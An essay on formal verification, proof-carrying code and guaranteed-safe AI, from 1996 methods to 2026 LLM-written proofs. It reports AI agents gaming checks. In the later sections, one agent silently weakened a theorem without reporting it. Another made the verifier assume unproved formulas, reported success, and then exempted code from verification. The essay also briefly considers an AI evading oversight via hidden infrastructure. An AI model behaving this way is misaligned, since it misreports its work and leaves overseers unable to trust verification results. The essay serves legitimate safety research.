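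Physical devices raise a different difficulty, because a chip follows its table of states only while its electronics behave as the designers assumed. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention a malicious chip design in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor until the charge opens a back door. A proof about the chip's instructions would miss this, because the formal model does not include the capacitor. A conservative model can also include dangerous states that the real device never reaches, so the lack of a safety proof may not mean that the device is unsafe.

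Omohundro later answered the worry about software that can't be proved safe by saying that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, and don't have to verify every program. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the completeness theorem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and 14 other researchers proposed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee rests on three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes how well the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

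The paper's parts roughly correspond to those of the 1996 system. It doesn't mention proof-carrying code or cite Necula, but it cites Tegmark and Omohundro and refers to "proof certificates".

| 1996 | 2024 | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary Alpha processor | World model | The Alpha has a published instruction set. A world model may have to describe patients or traffic, and AI may have learned it from data |
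| Safety checks on reads and writes | Safety specification | The policy either allows a read or forbids it. A specification may involve probabilities, or a vague concept such as harm |
| Generator and proof checker | Verifier | The checker accepts or rejects a proof. The verifier may offer only a probability bound, or an estimate that improves with more computation |
| Proof | Proof certificate | The untrusted producer supplies the proof. The verifier supplies the certificate |

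In the formal definition, a policy π determines how the AI chooses its actions. For each state and action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen next, because some uncertainties, such as how a person will react, are hard to express as a single probability. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. For a self-driving car, a regulator might require the probability of avoiding a crash to be at least 0.999999.

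The last row of the table matters most, because the 2024 definition leaves out Necula's division of labour between finding a proof and checking it. Under that definition, the verifier has to produce the result, whoever searches for the proof. The division appears only in a footnote about how a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that was very hard to find, and in the suggestion that rival countries or companies could check each other's certificates without much trust in each other.

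Guarantees about the world can also weaken over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over a million. People have to estimate ε from evidence because no proof supplies it. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a backup system if observations contradict the world model, whereas Necula and Lee had designed their method to make run-time checks unnecessary.

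Some of the paper's examples are close to the proof-carrying code of 1996. In one, an AI translates programs from C into Rust. The world model covers only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, and the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one but lack certain kinds of vulnerability. Other examples are much more ambitious, including an AI that diagnoses diseases and one that designs ways to stabilise the climate.

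*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker can make one plan work with less understanding of the world than it takes to guarantee safety against every harmful plan.

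### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024) criticised both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on an AI safety forum, and Omohundro replied in the comments. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that bugs in the onboard software would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

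Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday phenomena, and that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. His example was a mass on a spring, which obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is the distance from the resting point. The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, because its rate of change is v(m d²x/dt² + kx), which is zero, so the mass can never move further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. This bound holds only if the equation includes every force, so it no longer applies if someone pushes the mass. Other participants doubted that anything so simple exists for brains or large neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought it possible to constrain them.

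The disagreement was sharpest over DNA. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. One reader called this argument unfair because the 2024 paper describes synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Proving that a machine correctly checks each order against a list of those pathogens looks feasible. However, Tegmark and Omohundro had also written that AI should produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's argument does address that broader claim. A list also offers no protection against new pathogens, which are one of the main reasons to worry about AI in biology.

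Harm is hard to define as well as to predict. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and asks whether it then counts as misinformation. An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient to skip treatment, and the outcome scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the default is 0.7 and better advice would have led to 0.8, the chatbot caused harm. Someone still has to choose the default, score the outcomes and work out what the patient would otherwise have done. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit it would be difficult to apply in a complex world model.

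Omohundro also described a narrower plan when another participant in the debate asked whether he really hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He said he was focused on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and hardware, from attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could propose code, designs or actions, each with a proof that it meets a stated goal, and trusted systems would check the proof before using the proposal. This is the 1996 method with an AI as the code producer, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI or prove anything about how it works.

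Even this version has limits, as a self-described supporter of proof-carrying code explained. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to account for every system the program might contact. Omohundro's approach would instead require the database to have a proof that no request can compromise it. Each host would then protect itself, as in 1996, but a database without such a proof would remain exposed.

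Dickson also raised the problem that a proof about hardware, such as a DNA synthesiser, describes a design, and the buyer cannot easily tell whether the machine matches it. Similarly, someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which program is answering. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the host checks the same code that it then runs. For hardware, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest secure manufacturing and sensors that erase a device's cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it. They leave to future research the challenge of proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack.

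An AI might also avoid the protected infrastructure, for instance by building its own in a hidden location. Omohundro acknowledged that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single, proven infrastructure, and he expected the period before that to be the most dangerous. He hoped countries could monitor one another using sensors that provably reveal only agreed information, but said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well. Russell's proposal to work through chip manufacturers would help only with new chips, not those already in use.

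### Tegmark and the Safeguarded AI programme in 2025–26

In a later talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still opposed deploying the most powerful neural networks directly. He now called his alternative *vericoding*, in which a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. His group was applying formal verification to the messaging app Signal. Tegmark conjectured that as AI becomes more intelligent, it will be able to turn a larger fraction of its knowledge into code. He noted that cats cannot code at all, while people can express a modest fraction of what they know in code. Two species are weak evidence for a trend, and even if the fraction grows, it might leave out the most valuable skills.

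*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Someone could turn a safe tool into an agent just by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to build guaranteed safe AI, a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally led. ARIA planned to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI systems. One part would build a platform for writing world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. A second would develop the AI to use that platform, and a third would test the results in real applications.

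In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that specialised systems were no longer the best investment. It cancelled the second part and put more effort into the platform. It has since shifted the applications towards cybersecurity, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists microelectronics as another likely early focus. The programme kept the host's side of the 1996 design and left the producer's side to other companies' AI. ARIA attributes the change to AI progress rather than to the critics, but software and chips are also much easier to model exactly than human bodies or the climate.

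## 2024–26: language models write the code and the proof

In the 1996 experiments, a host could check a proof in milliseconds, but the producer often needed human help to find one. Language models have made proofs much easier to find, first for short functions and by 2026 for parts of real products, but they have helped less with deciding what to prove.

### A prototype from 2024

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed "proof-carrying code completions". A language model suggests code along with a proof that it is safe, and the programmer's computer checks the proof. The company that runs the model is the code producer, and the programmer is the host.

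Few programmers want to write formal specifications, so users of the system only pick a safety property, such as "no file path contains '..'", from a list. Every operation that could do damage, such as opening or writing a file, goes through a small set of functions. The chosen property becomes a precondition on each of these functions, and the model must prove it wherever its code calls one. In the prototype, Kamran and colleagues still wrote these preconditions by hand.

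They tried it on one task, a function that adds a file name to the path of a fixed folder. When GPT-4 wrote the function in Python, it joined the two. That is a known weakness, because "../" in a path means "go up one folder", so a malicious file name can lead to files elsewhere on the machine. GPT-4 then wrote the function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its first attempt cost about 11 cents and passed, because GPT-4 had given the function a precondition that rules out such names. That is a legitimate solution, but the function's caller now has to prove that the name is harmless or test it.

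Kamran and colleagues also made sure that the preconditions GPT-4 wrote did not contradict each other. If they had, no call to the function could have satisfied them all, and Dafny would have accepted any code inside it.

### Scores on short programs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Lean (a proof assistant). The model receives a specification, which it may not change, and has to write both the program and the proof. On most tasks it gets five attempts and sees the verifier's error messages after each failure. Typical solutions are under 100 lines.

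| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Vericoding in Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Vericoding in Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
| DafnyBench: completing the proof of an existing program | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96.8% |

The rates that Tegmark quotes in talks (82%, 44% and 27%) are the pooled ones. Pooling is reasonable here because the verifier identifies which answers pass, so a user could run nine models and keep any success. But it also allows nine times as many attempts as a single model gets. Tegmark also says that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 96% in a year, which compares one model in 2024 with a pool in 2025. For single models, it rose from 68% to 89%.

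Scores in Lean have risen quickly since then. Verina, one of the benchmark's sources, has 189 short tasks in Lean. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that the best model in mid-2025 completed 3.6% of the proofs in a single attempt. Bursuc and colleagues' best model solved 15.3% of the tasks that autumn. *P³* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Gemini-3-Pro solved 59.3% as an agent with access to Lean's tools, and 72.0% when it planned the program and the proof together. The same method reached 74.6% in another setup. Some of this improvement comes from the tools and the extra chances to repair a failed proof, not from the models. Gemini-3-Pro is no longer the newest model, so the current rate is probably higher.

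In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents looked for a better version of each Verina reference program and had to prove that the two always give the same result. They succeeded on 156 of the 189 programs. This kind of task needs no separate specification because the old program serves as one. However, any bugs in the old program carry over to the new one.

Scores are far lower when a model starts from an English description and must also write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 687 programming-contest problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.5%, and the paper's own system of seven cooperating agents succeeded on 7.8% of its attempts. These problems are harder than Verina's, so having to write the specification explains only part of the difference.

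### Larger programs

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one stage of a compiler correct in the proof assistant Rocq. The stage names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Claude proved that if the original program finishes with some value, the translated program finishes with a matching one. It wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in 96 hours, while Paraskevopoulou gave guidance and corrected two commands near the end. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a similar stage, but Claude used that proof as a template, so comparing the two times somewhat overstates Claude's advantage.

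Claude also had trouble with programs that never finish. The usual technique counts steps and requires the translated program to take at least as many as the original, but this stage can produce programs that take fewer. Claude removed the step count from the theorem without reporting the problem, then proved the weaker statement. Rocq correctly accepted the proof, since the weaker statement was true. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only while proving the final theorem. In proof-carrying code, substituting a weaker statement would have failed because the host computes the safety predicate itself.

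Other projects needed less supervision. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave an agent a description of 47 processor instructions and asked it to write a simulator for them. The agent wrote the specifications, program and proofs in 30 minutes without human help, producing 1,859 lines of Rocq. The same agent did not finish the task in Dafny within the time limit. Fang and Xiong think this is because Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved, whereas Dafny's solver often just times out. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared only one run in each language.

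*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel agents moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took about three person-years, according to Paraskevopoulou's essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), but its developers had no finished proof to work from.

### Signal

In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). In November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the same software.

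*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people worked with one agent to write the specifications, and a team of other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs cover several security properties of Signal's main code library, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The work took four weeks, according to a Wired article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026).

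As in Appel's foundational proof-carrying code, the theorems are about the machine instructions themselves. People have to get the specifications and the processor description right, and together these are about 26,000 lines. Appel's checker had about a tenth as many trusted lines but covered a much simpler property.

DeepMind's researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. The proofs failed for older versions with known flaws, which is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to detect real mistakes, at least of known kinds.

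The proofs cover only a small test program built around the library's one-to-one messaging code, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They do not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels (such as leaks through timing), as reported in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

### Defects that passed every proof

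Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used AI agents to build 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. The software included encryption routines, network protocols and a messaging client. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, divided the claims about the code into 49,280 small formulas. Automatic solvers proved nearly all of them, and an agent used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the rest. The agents wrote everything except one data structure, while a human supervised.

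Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand. The estimate rests on one case, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, which took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version.

Even so, the software contained serious defects. SSH, the standard method of logging in to a remote computer, derives its encryption keys by hashing four values, K, H, X and a session identifier, in that order. The agent's code put X before H. The proofs for this module covered only run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, and hashing values in the wrong order causes no such error. The opening handshake still worked, because it doesn't use the derived keys. Testing the program against a copy of itself would not have exposed the fault, since both copies would have derived the same wrong keys.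 It appeared when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a separate implementation, and the first encrypted packet came out wrong.

The agent's FrodoKEM code had a similar defect. The scheme packs the bits of a message into a series of numbers, and the agent always put two bits in each, which is correct only for the smallest version. Here too the proofs covered only run-time errors, and the code passed the official tests for the smallest version. The tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

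Both defects went undetected because nobody had formally specified the right answer. Necula and Lee's seven-instruction program had the same gap, since its proof would still have passed if the program had added 2 instead of 1. Philipp's agents proved that results were correct only for simpler components, such as the AES cipher and the standard hash functions. For the network protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they proved little more than the absence of run-time errors. The total of 49,280 formulas is therefore a poor measure of how much of the intended behaviour the proofs cover.

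### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

Writing a correct specification is harder than it looks, even for sorting a list of integers. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Each row of the table adds one requirement. Each wrong program meets all the requirements up to its row, and the last column shows its output for the list [3, 1, 3].

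| Requirement added | Wrong program that still passes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | [] |
| It is as long as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every value in it occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest value | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in the input occurs in it | Keep one copy of each value and fill up with the smallest | [1, 1, 3] |
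| Each value occurs equally often in both | None | [1, 3, 3] |

The last requirement makes the previous three unnecessary. Even the complete specification does not cover how long the program takes to run, which matters in cryptography because timing can reveal a secret key.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and a further 15% poorly translated from another language. When a specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one.

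Some "verified" programs have no specification of their results. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny, which software then translates into Python. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked only properties such as termination. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification.

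Vempaty and colleagues propose rejecting any program without such a link. The test takes less than a hundredth of a second, but it also rejects some good postconditions that are written out in full, and it accepts a definition that is always true. A stronger test runs the postcondition on answers known to be right or wrong. In the sorting example, a tester could supply the input [3, 1, 3] with the wrong answer [1, 1, 3]. That answer meets the first four requirements, which shows that they are too weak. An input without repeated values would not reveal the problem, because the first four requirements are sufficient for such lists. Vempaty and colleagues' own system enforces the link and checks the examples given in each problem, but 11–15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests.

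Another remedy is to have two models independently translate the same request into formal rules. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, automatically looks for a concrete case on which the two versions disagree, which a person can then decide. The method also looks for rules that conflict. In one example, a shop offers free shipping from $50 but also requires that adding items never lower the total. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50 cart costs $50, so no program can obey both rules. Three models each wrote a program for this shop, along with 134 to 745 tests, and every program passed its own tests while breaking one of the rules.

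Across ten such tasks, the models' programs broke the rules 33 times, and the models' own tests missed every case. Shashank's method caught all but three, which came from a single ambiguous phrase that was interpreted the same way in both translations and all three programs. Comparing independent versions therefore finds many errors, but not those that all the models share.

### Trusting the verifier

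A correct specification helps only if the verifier is also reliable. Lean and Rocq build an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, as Appel advocated.

Dafny, Verus and SPARK instead turn the program into logical formulas and pass them to automatic solvers. Normally the solver reports that a formula holds without giving a proof that a small checker could verify. Users therefore have to trust the translator and the solver, which are both large programs. SPARK can try several solvers on a formula but needs only one to succeed, so a bug in any of them can make it accept a false claim. Shashank's method for hardware designs is stricter and accepts a proof only if two different engines agree.

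| Project | Tool | What must be correct besides the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues' Signal proofs | Lean | The kernel and the description of the processor |
| Fang and Xiong's processor simulator | Rocq | The kernel, the translation to C++, the C++ compiler and some unproved C++ code |
| Philipp's security software | SPARK | The verifier, its solvers, the Ada compiler and some unproved Ada code |

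A soundness bug is an error that lets a verifier accept a false statement. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove anything, so one such bug could make it possible to "prove" any program safe. People who write proofs by hand seldom run into these bugs and usually report the ones they find. An AI that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever passes is in effect searching for bugs as well as proofs, even if nobody intended it to.

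AI agents already exploit easier loopholes. When Philipp's agent could not prove some formulas, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from verification. An automatic check can reject most such commands, although SPARK programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to exempt code. A soundness bug is harder to guard against because nobody knows in advance what to forbid.

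Independent checkers reduce this danger. Lean can export a finished proof, and a checker written by other people in another language can test it again. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in both. Shashank notes that independently written programs fail together more often than chance would predict, which somewhat weakens this protection. A second checker also doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

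### Who checks the proof

Kamran and colleagues' prototype leaves the final check to the programmer's computer, as proof-carrying code does, but that computer has to rerun Dafny's solver instead of just checking a finished proof. That could be slow for large programs. Philipp's full verification in SPARK takes hours.

In the larger projects of 2026, the developers check the proofs before release. DeepMind has published its Lean files, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check, but a phone does not repeat it when installing Signal. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar arrangement for a cryptographic library, in which agents write some of the Lean proofs and Microsoft publishes the proofs with the code. Users still rely on the supplier's signature to show that they have received the version the proofs cover. This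 works well when the supplier is honest and wants to avoid mistakes, but it offers little protection against a supplier nobody trusts, which was the problem Necula and Lee set out to solve.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to an AI's answers as well as its programs. An AI might calculate someone's tax and attach a proof that the result follows from the signed documents and the published rules. The recipient checks the proof before acting on the answer, and records a commitment to both that an auditor can examine later. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and product recommendations. The method requires rules precise enough for a computer to decide whether an answer complies, so it can't handle ordinary prose. It also can't establish that the documents are truthful or that the formal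 rules match the law.
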